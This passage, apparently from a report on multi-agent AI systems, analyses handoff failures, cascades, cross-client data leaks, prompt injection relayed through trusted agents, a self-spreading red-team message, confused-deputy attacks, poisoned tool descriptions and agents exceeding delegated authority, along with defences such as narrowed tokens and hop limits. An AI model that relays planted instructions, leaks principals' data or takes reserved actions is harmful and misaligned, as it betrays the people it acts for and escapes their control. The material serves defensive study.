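Microsoft's revision is the best available reply, because it corrects a taxonomy using evidence from working systems. The 2025 version drew on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, then spent twelve months testing deployed agents. According to Microsoft, the findings confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed failures that nobody on the team had anticipated. Agents that operate a screen had also moved from research into production, and the original taxonomy had no category for attacks on them.

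The reply has limits. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name the predictions that proved false, and it describes seven additions but no removals, so readers can't tell which of the old categories belong on the list. Red-teamers also look for what an attacker could do, so they are unlikely to notice two well-behaved agents blocking a calendar, or prices rising gradually across a market. The revision is therefore good evidence that a list of attacks needs regular correction, but much weaker evidence that existing lists cover failures without an attacker.

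A firm can allow for this by keeping a fourth heading for failures that fit none of the three classes. It should record surprises there before anyone tries to explain them, and review the entries whenever it updates the map. If similar cases keep appearing there, the firm should change its classes.

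## Technical failures without an attacker

### Misread handoffs

Many technical failures happen without an attacker. A handoff between agents can fail because the message is incomplete or ambiguous. Suppose Leah's agent asks a room-finding agent for a room for six people on Tuesday at ten. Leah's agent doesn't mention that one visitor uses a wheelchair, because that fact is in Leah's diary and not in her request. The message also gives no end time, so the room-finding agent guesses that the meeting will last an hour. It takes "Tuesday" to mean tomorrow, but Leah meant Tuesday of the following week. An attacker could cause the same mistakes with planted instructions, but here the message arrived exactly as Leah's agent wrote it.

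Two organisations can agree on a message field and still interpret it differently. Suppose the contract between Leah's practice and Omar's firm requires a field called "deadline" in every request for drawings. Omar's firm takes this to mean the day the builders need the drawings on site, while Leah's practice takes it to mean the day the drawings leave the office, after which the client has five working days to approve them. Omar's agent enters Friday 12 June, Leah's agent schedules the drawings to leave that day, and the builders wait a week. A program that checks the message would miss the error because the field contains a valid date. Within one firm, someone could ask the other department what it means by the word and settle on a definition. Here, neither firm can read the other's internal instructions, so they may not discover the difference until the work is late.

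Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied handoffs between agents with separate principals. They recorded more than 2,500 runs on current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with its own documents and tools, and could communicate with the others only by message. When agents passed work on, they often dropped or changed conditions such as price ceilings, renewal caps and approval gates. In one run, a coordinating agent obtained a legal approval that capped a customer's renewal increase at 7 per cent. It never sent the approval to the agent that kept the customer records, so the records lacked the cap.

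Agents also failed to ask for what they needed. In one legal task, the lead agent's memo listed an expert's report as "not provided". Another agent in the lead's directory had the report, but the lead never contacted that agent. Whether a lead contacted other agents depended mostly on whether the task named the documents they held. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated tagging, with people checking the consequential cases. They claim only that these failures occur and make no claim about how often.

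### What MAST counted

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories. Human experts helped develop it by closely analysing 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did. A language model judge, OpenAI's o1, then extended the labelling to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all of which are now old.

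System design problems, such as an agent disobeying its task or failing to recognise when to stop, made up 44.2 per cent of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as drifting from the task or ignoring another agent's messages, made up 32.3 per cent. Poor checking of results made up the remaining 23.5 per cent.

Handoff errors in the narrow sense were a small share of the failures. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8 per cent of all the failures found, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 per cent and withholding information for 0.8 per cent. These figures don't show how often a handoff goes wrong. Omissions are also hard to spot in a trace, because the labeller has to know what should have been there. The taxonomy is based on agents that cooperate for one principal, so it is little help in understanding handoff errors between firms, such as those that arise when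 two firms define "deadline" differently.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to investigation agents running on three newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66 per cent of Gemini's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applied the labels to systems built on smaller open models. Both studies used MAST to examine their own systems, so their results don't show whether the original shares still hold.

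### Cascades

In a cascade, an agent accepts a wrong output as valid input, and the consequences grow as other agents act on it. Suppose a lift on Omar's site needs a crane for four days, but an agent summarising the engineer's notes writes "four hours". The hiring agent finds a crane that is free on Tuesday morning, another agent asks the council to close the road until noon, and a third writes to the neighbours. By Tuesday afternoon the lift is barely under way, the crane is due elsewhere and the road has to reopen.

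Every agent after the first did its job correctly with the figure it had. The mistake became harder to see because the engineer's notes were not passed on at the first handoff, and the wrong figure now appears in a booking, a permit and a letter, which seem to confirm one another.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, and the chain ended with a confident estimate.

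Agents could stop a cascade by checking claims against their source. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in their collection where an agent did this to test another agent's factual claim, though some agents redid calculations. In one run, the only agent with web access made two requests, which its environment refused. It told the others that it had no access and never tried another route that was available to it. The team failed. A different agent with the same access found that route and answered the question.

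Agents may also exceed their authority more often as delegation chains get longer. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reliability engineering, cite experiments in which this happened in some hierarchies, even when more of the work got done.

### How well later agents repair mistakes

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often later agents corrected or introduced errors. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about Python, logic and general exam subjects. He compared a simple chain with one that used structured handoffs, in which software validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format.

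The structured version did much better in some cases. With Claude in all three roles, for example, accuracy on the Python questions rose from 61 to 98 per cent. On the logic questions every gain in the table was under four points, and in 5 of the 24 comparisons the structured version did slightly worse.

Better handoffs probably did not cause the largest gains, though. Claude answered 54 per cent of the Python questions correctly on its own and 96 per cent as planner in the structured version, even though the planner goes first and receives nothing from another agent. So most of the improvement came before any handoff, perhaps because the structured version had a different way of requesting or recording answers. Barrak's results therefore support structured handoffs less strongly than the 36-point gain suggests.

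Later agents repaired many of the planner's errors. As planner on the exam questions, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers out of 526, but only 84 of the final answers were wrong. Even so, both arrangements with GPT-4o as planner were less accurate on these questions than Gemini alone. Claude, as critic, corrected a wrong answer in about 3 per cent of cases but made a right one wrong in nearly 2 per cent. Barrak could measure this because he had the correct answers, which a firm running agents on live work usually doesn't have.

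### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and one failed step ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Now add a check after each step that catches and corrects 70 per cent of errors. The failure rate per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.6 per cent (0.02 × 0.3), and the whole job succeeds 89 per cent of the time:

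0.994²⁰ ≈ 0.89

This assumes the check never damages correct work. If it spoils 1 per cent of the correct steps, each step succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.7) and the whole job succeeds only 73 per cent of the time. If it spoils more than about 1.4 per cent, the firm would be better off without the check.

The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently, so that a failure at one step doesn't make a failure at another more or less likely. But real jobs differ in difficulty, and failures may be concentrated in the harder ones. With 20 steps that are each 98 per cent reliable, anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent of jobs can succeed. The figure is 98 per cent if all the failures fall on the same 2 per cent of jobs, and 60 per cent if no two failures fall on the same job, because 40 per cent of jobs then fail (20 × 2 per cent). The 98 per cent reliability of each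 step may also come from tests in which every step received sound input. The formula therefore gives a first estimate, but a firm has to run whole jobs and count the successes to know how often they succeed.

Dependence between agents weakens checks the most, as it did with the three invoice checkers that shared a model. If a checking agent catches only 20 per cent of errors because it has the same blind spots as the agent it checks, the 20-step job succeeds 72 per cent of the time, which is little better than with no check. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents on the same model often fail together.

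The same caution applies to layers of checks. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026) describes a system with three layers of checks before anything is published: fixed tests in ordinary code, review by an independent agent, and escalation to a person. Using code, a model and a person is sensible partly because they are likely to miss different errors.

### Leaks between principals

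In a data leak of this kind, one principal's information appears in work for another. Suppose Leah's practice designs buildings for two rival developers and uses one agent for both. In March, the agent reads the first developer's confidential budget, which it needs for its work, and keeps a note of it. In May, Leah asks the agent for a letter to the second developer explaining why costs per square metre have risen. The agent includes the first developer's figure as a comparison. Nobody stole the figure or asked for it. The agent included it because it was in memory and relevant to the letter, and models tend to include relevant information.

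*CIMemories* (2026), a benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, measures whether models share stored details in the wrong setting. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the benchmark gives a model an invented person's profile and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. For each task, it labels the details that would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in the loan application. Frontier models violated these labels for up to 69 per cent of details, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). The benchmark tests whether one person's details reach the wrong recipient, so it is only indirect evidence about leaks between two clients, although preventing either kind of leak depends on the model's judgement of what belongs in which setting.

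The share of details leaked also grows with use. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26 per cent of the details at least once after 48 *CIMemories* tasks. A version trained to judge what each context allows stayed below 5 per cent. Finding no leaks in a short trial of a new agent may therefore be weak evidence that it won't leak details during its first year.

*PiSAs* (2026) comes closer to Leah's case because it tests systems that several users share. None of the tested configurations achieved acceptable privacy. All the users are cooperative and each test covers a single task, so the study leaves out attackers and information that resurfaces months later.

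Agents can also give away their own principal's secrets. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, the agents of a vendor and a client settled a dispute over a service outage for $24,000. Their filings matched and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but those checks did not detect that the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage while arguing its case.

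### Fixed formats and questions

The most direct control on misread handoffs is a fixed message format with required fields. For the room booking, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Project meeting with Omar's firm |
| Start | Tuesday 16 June 2026, 10:00, London time |
| End | 11:00 |
| People | Six, one using a wheelchair |
| Spending limit | £80, charged to the project |
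| Not yet known | Whether they need a screen |
| May be shared with the venue | Date, times, number of people and access needs |

Ordinary code can reject a message with a missing field before any agent acts on it. *Maat* (2026) proposes checks like this at each handoff, including one for names and other details that change along the way. Its mapping of these checks to MAST's failure modes is conceptual, so it doesn't show how many failures the checks would prevent.

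Strict formats can cause failures because models sometimes don't produce them correctly. *MASLab* (2025) tested one agent framework with an older and fairly small model, and format errors caused 57 per cent of its failures on a set of mathematics problems. Current models probably do better, but a firm should still count rejected messages and decide what happens to the tasks that depended on them.

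A format also can't settle what a word means. Omar's firm and Leah's practice would do better to replace "deadline" with two fields, "drawings leave the office on" and "builders need drawings on site by". Repeating a message back only helps if the agent uses different words. If Leah's agent replies "deadline 12 June, confirmed", the misunderstanding remains, but the reply "the drawings will reach the site on 19 June" exposes it. Somebody at each firm still has to write the definitions and keep them up to date, which becomes laborious with fifty counterparties.

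When a field is empty, the receiving agent should ask about it. The format needs to allow "unknown", since an agent that must fill every field may invent a value. Asking takes time and can fail. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, some agents kept asking for records after the others had replied that these were unavailable, and some teams never finished. Some lead agents asked a question but filed their work before the answer came, which happened more often in larger teams. A firm can block filing while a question is open and send the question to a person after, say, an hour. Too many questions will overwhelm that person, so the firm should apply this rule only to fields where a wrong guess would do serious harm.

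### Checking against the original request

A person or system should compare the finished work with the principal's original request. In the crane example, a reviewer who saw only the summary would have approved the four-hour booking because it matched, but one who also had the engineer's notes could have caught the error. Each handoff therefore has to include the original request and its sources, which makes handoffs longer and gives more agents access to that material.

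Comparison with the original request should be a mandatory step in the task. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents verify claims only where the protocol required it. Code can easily compare dates, amounts and names, but a person or another model must judge whether a design meets a client's wishes, and that judgment has the weaknesses already described. The comparison also can't correct a mistake in the original request.

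### Keeping principals' information apart

Telling an agent to keep a secret is a weak control. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites a test of negotiating agents, MAGPIE, in which leakage reached 56 per cent despite explicit instructions not to disclose. It is safer if the model never has the information. Leah's practice can run a separate agent for each developer, with its own memory, files and login, so that the second developer's letter can't contain the first one's budget.

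Separate contexts cost more to run and prevent agents from carrying over some legitimate lessons from one project to the next. They also fail if the agents still share material somewhere, for instance in a folder of past letters. *PiSAs* found that partitioning moved violations elsewhere without removing them. A firm that separates its agents should therefore check the places where their work is combined.

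Within each context, agents should send only the data the task needs. To arrange a meeting, Leah's agent can tell Omar's agent that she is free at ten without sending her diary. This conflicts with the advice to pass on the original request, because a receiver with fewer facts is less likely to notice a mistake. One workable compromise is to pass the full request between agents that work for the same client and only derived facts to anyone else. Omar's agent then can't check whether Leah is free, so Leah's agent must check this before it sends the message.

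### Saved states and fixed workflows

Some errors will get past every check, so a firm should save the state of a job at set points that it can return to. If it discovers the crane mistake on Monday, it can restore the schedule from before the bad summary and run the later steps again. This takes storage and repeats work, and it also removes any good changes made since the save unless somebody picks them out. The firm needs records of what each agent received and produced so that it can find the step that went wrong. Restoring a saved state can't recall a letter to the neighbours or undo an entry in the council's system, so the best place for a save, and for the most careful check, is just before a step that has effects outside the firm.

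A firm can also avoid many of these failures by using fewer agents. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps and calls a language model only where needed, for example to read an email. Developers can test each route in advance, and an agent can't add new ones. But the workflow will stop or do the wrong thing in cases nobody planned for, and the model can still misread the email.

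Some theoretical work supports keeping the system simple. Pan and colleagues cite a result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that when no new information arrives from outside, a single ideal decision-maker with all the information can do at least as well as a chain of delegates. Real models are not ideal, and may handle a long task better when it is split into parts. But the result is still a reason to ask what each extra agent contributes, such as access to other data, a different authority or an independent check. The room-finding agent books from a known list under a fixed spending limit, so a short program could probably replace it. Negotiating a date with Omar's agent is harder to script, because Leah's practice doesn't control that agent's replies.

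## Technical failures caused by hostile messages

Leah's practice can't control what Omar's agent sends. Omar's firm can't fully control it either, because outsiders write some of what its agent reads. Suppose a supplier that has never contacted Leah's practice sends Omar's firm a price list with a hidden line instructing any agent that reads it to collect client lists from business partners. Omar's agent treats this as part of its task and asks Leah's agent for the practice's client list. Leah's agent sends it because it recognises Omar's firm, which it deals with every week.

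### Injection through a trusted agent

The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, traces the problem to the lack of clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A language model receives Leah's request and an incoming message as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words it should follow.

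A message from a trusted agent can contain text from anyone whose words that agent has read. Even if Omar's firm is trustworthy, a particular sentence from its agent may therefore be unsafe to act on. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile text that passes through harmless agents and does damage only when it reaches one with greater privileges. Tests of the harmless agents might miss the danger because they show only a strange summary.

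Planted text can also outlast its source. If Omar's agent saves the line as a note on dealing with partners, the agent may repeat the request to a third firm next month, after someone has found and deleted the price list.

### Microsoft Research's self-spreading message

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that its researchers made on a live internal platform with over 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated the agents every few minutes, so they kept working without human prompts. They could post in a public forum, send each other direct messages, schedule meetings, transfer currency and trade goods. By the time of the tests, they had built up reputations and weeks of conversations.

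The platform had some basic guardrails. Agents voted on each other's contributions, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. The platform also limited tool use and made each agent wait 30 minutes between posts.

The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a game, with instructions to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and pass the same instructions on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating until the agents reached their action limits, after more than twelve minutes in total. This used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals. The attack could have used up an agent's budget for other work even if the agent had no private data to leak.

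The 30-minute wait was little use because it applied to posts, and this message spread directly from agent to agent. The action limits stopped it, but only after every agent in the group had disclosed data.

In another test, the attacker told one agent that it was helping a second agent settle in, and asked it to report back on the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, and over five messages the second agent revealed its principal's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. Nothing after the first hop showed that the attacker was involved. A filter that looked for copies of a known hostile message might have caught the game, but it would probably have missed the questionnaire.

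These are individual cases, and Microsoft Research gives no success rate for them. Some agents also became more resistant to attacks. One wrote a manifesto about privacy, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but it depends on agents adopting ideas from one another, which is also how the attacks spread. Microsoft Research used the same platform to test manipulated reputations and false witnesses, which are social failures.

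### A simple model of spread

The average number of further agents that each affected agent affects is called R, as in the study of epidemics:

R = number of agents contacted × share that comply

If each affected agent contacts four others and 30 per cent comply, R is 1.2. Each affected agent more than replaces itself, so the spread can keep growing. At 20 per cent, R is 0.8 and the spread dies out. It affects five agents on average, including the first:

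1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

A spread with R above 1 can still die out early, because the first few agents may happen to refuse. Let q be the chance of this. Each of the four contacts either refuses (0.7) or complies and starts a branch that later dies out (0.3 × q). All four have to end in one of these ways, so:

q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴, which gives q ≈ 0.6

In this example, a single hostile message released in a test would disappear about 60 per cent of the time, even though the network can sustain a growing spread. A firm that sees the message disappear has therefore learned little about whether hostile messages can spread through its network.

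In Microsoft's test, the message moved around a circle of agents. Each agent chose one next target, so R could not exceed 1 even when every agent complied. If each agent had contacted two new agents and all had complied, R would have been 2. R measures growth rather than harm, and six people's agents disclosed private data even though the message did not multiply.

The number of agents a message reaches matters as much as the model's resistance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the same calculation to trading agents and notes that a tenfold drop in compliance is cancelled out if each message reaches ten times as many agents. Using published success rates for injections, the study estimates that even the most resistant model it considers would exceed the threshold on a forum with more than ten agents where every agent reads every post. A shared folder could have the same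 effect if every agent reads each new file.

The model describes only the early phase, before the message starts reaching agents it has already affected. It also assumes that agents comply independently, which copies of the same AI model may not do. The number of contacts can also vary widely between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured early values of R between 1.3 and 2.1 in a simulated population, where a single agent infected 19 others. The study calls these values indicative because they rest on three runs per model. It suggests screening what the most widely read agents share, since this could prevent a disproportionate part of the spread.

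A firm has to estimate R for each deployment rather than take it from a benchmark, because repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and permission checks can all shift the threshold (*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

### Borrowed and inflated authority

Planted text does the most damage when it reaches an agent with permission to do something valuable. Borrowed authority occurs when an agent that lacks permission for an action gets a permitted agent to act on its behalf. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. Suppose Leah's agent can read only the staff directory, but the human resources agent can read complete personnel files. Leah asks for help planning a team trip. Her agent asks the human resources agent what it should know about each traveller, and the reply includes salaries and medical notes. The file system allowed the access because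 the human resources agent had permission to read the files, and nobody checked whether Leah did.

*EAIR* (2026) includes a test in which an assistant that can use only a public directory has to consult a specialist whose tool returns a person's full record. The user makes a legitimate planning request and never asks for private data. Four fields in each record contain unique markers, which make any disclosure easy to trace. The test examines whether the specialist receives the user's identity and limits along with the request. Without them, the specialist can judge the request only by how reasonable it sounds.

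An agent can also falsely claim a role or permission. Microsoft warns of compromised agents that make such claims to a coordinating agent, which then grants them more access without verifying the claims. An attacker may need only a plausible sentence to gain this access, whereas in ordinary software they would exploit a flaw in a system call.

The experiments on longer delegation chains cited in Pan and colleagues' "Reliability Engineering for AI Systems" involved no attacker. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which users had reserved certain actions for themselves. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments but leave the user to approve them. The agents had tools for both the preparation and the reserved action.

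The system carried out a reserved action in 2.7 per cent of tasks with one level of supervising agents and in 19.8 per cent with three, although its task completion rate was also 4.6 percentage points higher with three. A single agent with the same tools stayed at or below 1 per cent. More than seven in ten losses of the user's restriction happened at the first handoff, whatever the number of levels. The extra levels therefore did harm mainly by giving agents that had never received the restriction more chances to act, rather than by creating new places to lose it.

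These figures are averages over five models. With three levels, the rate was only 1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but 33.5 per cent for Qwen3.7 Plus. Sol often left out the restriction when it delegated work, but its copies mostly avoided the reserved action anyway. When Xu and colleagues had Sol direct workers running on the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate with three levels rose to 39.5 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent when Nano filled every role. A firm that uses a strong model to direct cheaper ones could therefore end up with a less safe system than it would expect from testing each model separately.

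The experiment can't isolate the effect of depth, because deeper systems also had more handoffs and more agents able to use tools. It also doesn't show how much worse an attacker could make things. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), four models exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, and harmless pressures, such as those that arise in ordinary work, caused more of these failures than malicious injections did. A filter for hostile text would not prevent the failures that harmless pressures cause.

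### Poisoned tools

An agent learns how to use a tool from a written description. A tool is poisoned when somebody puts hostile instructions into that description. Suppose the room-finding agent uses an outside booking service, and somebody adds a line to the service's description saying that every booking must include the organiser's full diary. The booking still works, but the agent also sends Leah's diary to the service. A reviewer who checks only the program code would miss the change.

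Malicious instructions in one tool's description can also affect how an agent uses other tools. Microsoft describes malicious Model Context Protocol servers that override how an agent uses trusted servers. An agent may therefore be at risk from a tool it has never called if its model reads the tool's description. Tool results pose the same risk because the model reads them too.

This already happens in practice. Microsoft counts 99 entries for software related to the protocol that were published in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in 2025. These include ordinary software flaws, so the number isn't a count of poisoned descriptions. Microsoft also reports 336 malicious plug-ins in the marketplace for the OpenClaw framework, some of which posed as trading bots and stole login details.

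### What authentication proves

Authentication shows who sent a message, or at least which account or key the sender used. The Agent2Agent protocol uses established web methods for this. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) explains that access tokens identify the agents, encryption protects messages in transit, and digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has altered them. Without these measures, anyone could pretend to be Omar's agent.

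Checking who sent a message and whether it was altered would not have protected Leah's client list, because Omar's agent really did send the request and it arrived unchanged. Authentication can't show that the idea for the request came from Omar's firm, that anyone there had authority to make it, or that it was safe for Leah's agent to reply. Yao and colleagues say that protocols secure "syntax, not semantics". The hostile message in Microsoft Research's test also needed no forged sender, because each agent passed it on itself.

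Even proof of who sent a message depends on how a firm sets up the protocol. Louck and colleagues tested another standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, in which message signatures are optional, and found serious flaws when the strict settings were off. They assessed Agent2Agent only from published literature. Leah's practice would also need shared identity registers to check whether an unfamiliar agent belongs to a reputable firm, because a valid key does not establish this.

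Authorisation is a separate check on what the sender may do. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules cover part of this. The rules tie each access token to one server and support short-lived tokens. But they don't require an agent to narrow its authority when it delegates, and they provide no record of delegation across a chain of agents. According to the paper, none of three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, restricts delegated authority by default. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such restrictions, but a developer can easily check this finding.

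### Tracking sources and separating data

If Leah's agent had been given a record showing that the request for clients came from a supplier's price list, it could have refused. Software can keep such a record by labelling text with its source when the text arrives and keeping the label attached whenever the text is passed on. The agent shouldn't write the labels itself, because planted text could cause it to change them.

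Labels are hard to preserve when an agent rewrites text. The friendly questionnaire in Microsoft Research's test contained none of the attacker's sentences, so a label attached to those sentences would have disappeared. It is safer to treat everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. But almost everything written by an agent that reads email will soon carry the label, and people may start to ignore it. Labels are also lost between firms unless both sides maintain them. Without that cooperation, Leah's practice has to treat every message from Omar's agent as text from an unknown source.

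A system that keeps data apart from instructions depends less on the label. A comments field can hold a request for a client list, while a field that accepts only a date can't, so a firm should keep free-text fields away from agents with powerful tools where possible. CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, goes further by turning the user's command into a small program and running it through software that tracks where each piece of data came from. Text in an email can then supply a value, such as a room number, but it can't silently add a step. The value may still be false, and a fixed program is better suited to tasks whose steps are clear in advance than to open-ended negotiation.

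Some systems use a trained classifier to detect injections. This can lower an attacker's success rate, but the Forum advises against relying on detection alone because research on these defences is still maturing. Yao and colleagues go further, arguing that designers should make unsafe actions impossible from the start because a monitor that checks for them can miss some. This works well for a client list that the agent never needs, but it is harder when the agent needs the list and only some uses of it are harmful.

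The Forum's brief also discusses a rule that no agent in a high-risk use should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages outside. In a network, a firm has to apply this rule to connected agents as a group. Leah's practice might have one agent that reads enquiries from strangers, another that reads client files and a third that sends email. Each agent would comply on its own, but if they can message one another, an attacker could plant text in an enquiry that causes them to email client data to an outsider.

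### Narrowing and rechecking authority

A hostile message can't make an agent use permissions it doesn't have. At each delegation, a firm should therefore give the receiving agent only the permissions its task requires. The room-finding agent needs to see free rooms and charge up to £80, but it doesn't need Leah's login, which would also give it access to her email and client files.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested a program that issued a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation and checked it before every action. In their synthetic environment, a hijacked agent with an ordinary shared token could reach all 8,100 possible actions. With the narrower token, it could reach 1.5 on average. The size of the reduction means little because they chose the size of the environment, but the result shows that a hijacked agent's reach can depend on its task instead of the whole system. One of their tests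 also showed that a stolen token still works if the thief can present the victim's identity.

Agents may be bad at deciding how narrow the authority should be. In one defence that Xu and colleagues tried, each agent passed on a policy that the next could keep or tighten but never loosen. This eliminated the reserved actions, but the agents couldn't foresee what later work would need and tightened the policy far too much. It blocked up to 54.5 per cent of attempted calls that the task required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

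Their other defence worked better. It drew up a policy once, from the user's original request, and kept it outside the chain of agents. Software then checked every pending action against that policy. Unauthorised actions fell in all six combinations of models, though not to zero, and task completion fell by only 1.6 points overall. Mistakes in the handoffs mattered less because the check didn't rely on the handoffs. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation.

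A firm can have people set firm limits on each agent's login and have software recheck each privileged action within those limits. The check should cover the amount and the recipient as well as the name of the tool. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also compares each request with earlier actions, because two permitted actions can be harmful together, such as reading a client list and then emailing a stranger. The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, but the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The main drawback is therefore that the checks block some legitimate work.

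Neither control prevents misuse of the authority an agent still has. Planted text could still make the room-finding agent spend £80 on a room nobody wants. In the better defence, an AI agent wrote the policy after reading the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description might mislead that agent. Xu and colleagues did not test this. When the software refers an uncertain case to a person, the result depends on how carefully that person reads the request. Pan and colleagues consider controls of this kind sound practice but caution that nobody has yet measured how much they reduce failures in real use.

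### Limits on forwarding and fixed tool versions

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits R into five factors that a firm can reduce separately. The values below are invented:

| Factor | Example | Control that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents contacted per hour | 2 | Closing or restricting message channels |
| Hours an affected agent stays active | 5 | Detecting it and revoking its login |
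| Share of messages delivered | 80% | Quarantining suspect messages |
| Share that succeed when delivered | 25% | Keeping data apart from instructions |
| Share that then persist in the receiving agent | 60% | Restarting agents from a state they can't alter |

Multiplying the five factors gives an R of 1.2. If the firm revokes an affected agent's login after three hours instead of five, R falls to 0.72, even though the agents are as easy to fool as before. According to the study, shared systems and logins break the model's assumptions in real use, so R is useful for comparing controls but doesn't predict how many agents an attack will reach.

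Microsoft Research suggests limiting the number of hops and the rate of messages, and quarantining when something seems to be spreading. A hop limit caps how many times agents can pass a message on. If each affected agent affects 1.2 others on average (R = 1.2) and the limit is three forwards, a message affects an average of 5.4 agents (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73) before it stops. The surrounding software must carry the count from task to task, because otherwise the count would restart at zero when an agent rewrites a request. Long but legitimate chains of work will also sometimes reach the limit.

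A rate limit mainly slows the spread of a hostile message, which gives people more time to notice it. If each agent can contact only one new agent an hour, a message that would have passed through six agents within minutes needs several hours. The delay helps less if nobody is watching overnight. A single forum post can still reach every agent, so the limit has to count the agents that can read a message as well as the messages sent.

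For poisoned tools, Microsoft recommends pinning versions, so that an agent keeps using the version the firm reviewed until somebody approves a new one. The firm should pin the tool's description as well as its code, and compare the old and new versions whenever either changes. Leah's practice would then have seen the new line about diaries before its agent did. But pinning delays useful security fixes and preserves any hostile text that the first review missed. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can also change what it does or returns without changing the description, so the agent still has to treat every result as untrusted.

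## Operational failures in running and supervising agents

Narrow logins, message limits and pinned tools only work if somebody revokes the logins, reads the alerts and reviews new versions. These controls fail when nobody is assigned these tasks, or when the person assigned can't keep up.

### Finding the cause and the person responsible

Suppose Leah's practice submits a planning application a day late. She wants to know which agent caused the delay and who at the practice is responsible for that agent.

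The cause of a failed run is sometimes hard to find because the record is incomplete. Each agent may log only part of what happened, and if one kept no log, nobody can reconstruct what it received. Even with a complete record, people can disagree about which step caused the failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that agreement is often low among people who analyze failed runs.

They may disagree partly because "cause" has more than one sensible definition. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails, and attributes the failure to the agent that took it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for a step whose correction would have changed the outcome, and one failed run may contain several. When the crane was booked for four hours instead of four days, correcting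 the bad summary would have prevented the failure. But failure only became inevitable later, when it was too late to change the booking, so the two definitions can identify different agents.

Sometimes several reasonable actions together cause the harm. Suppose the application's schedule has three spare days, and each agent may postpone its task by one day for a good reason. Four agents do so, and the application is a day late. Under a test that corrects one step at a time, all four are at fault, because the application would have been on time if any one of them had kept to its date. If five agents had each taken a day, none would be at fault under the same test, because correcting one delay would still leave the application late. Under the point-of-no-return definition, the fourth delay is at fault in both cases, only because of its place in the order.

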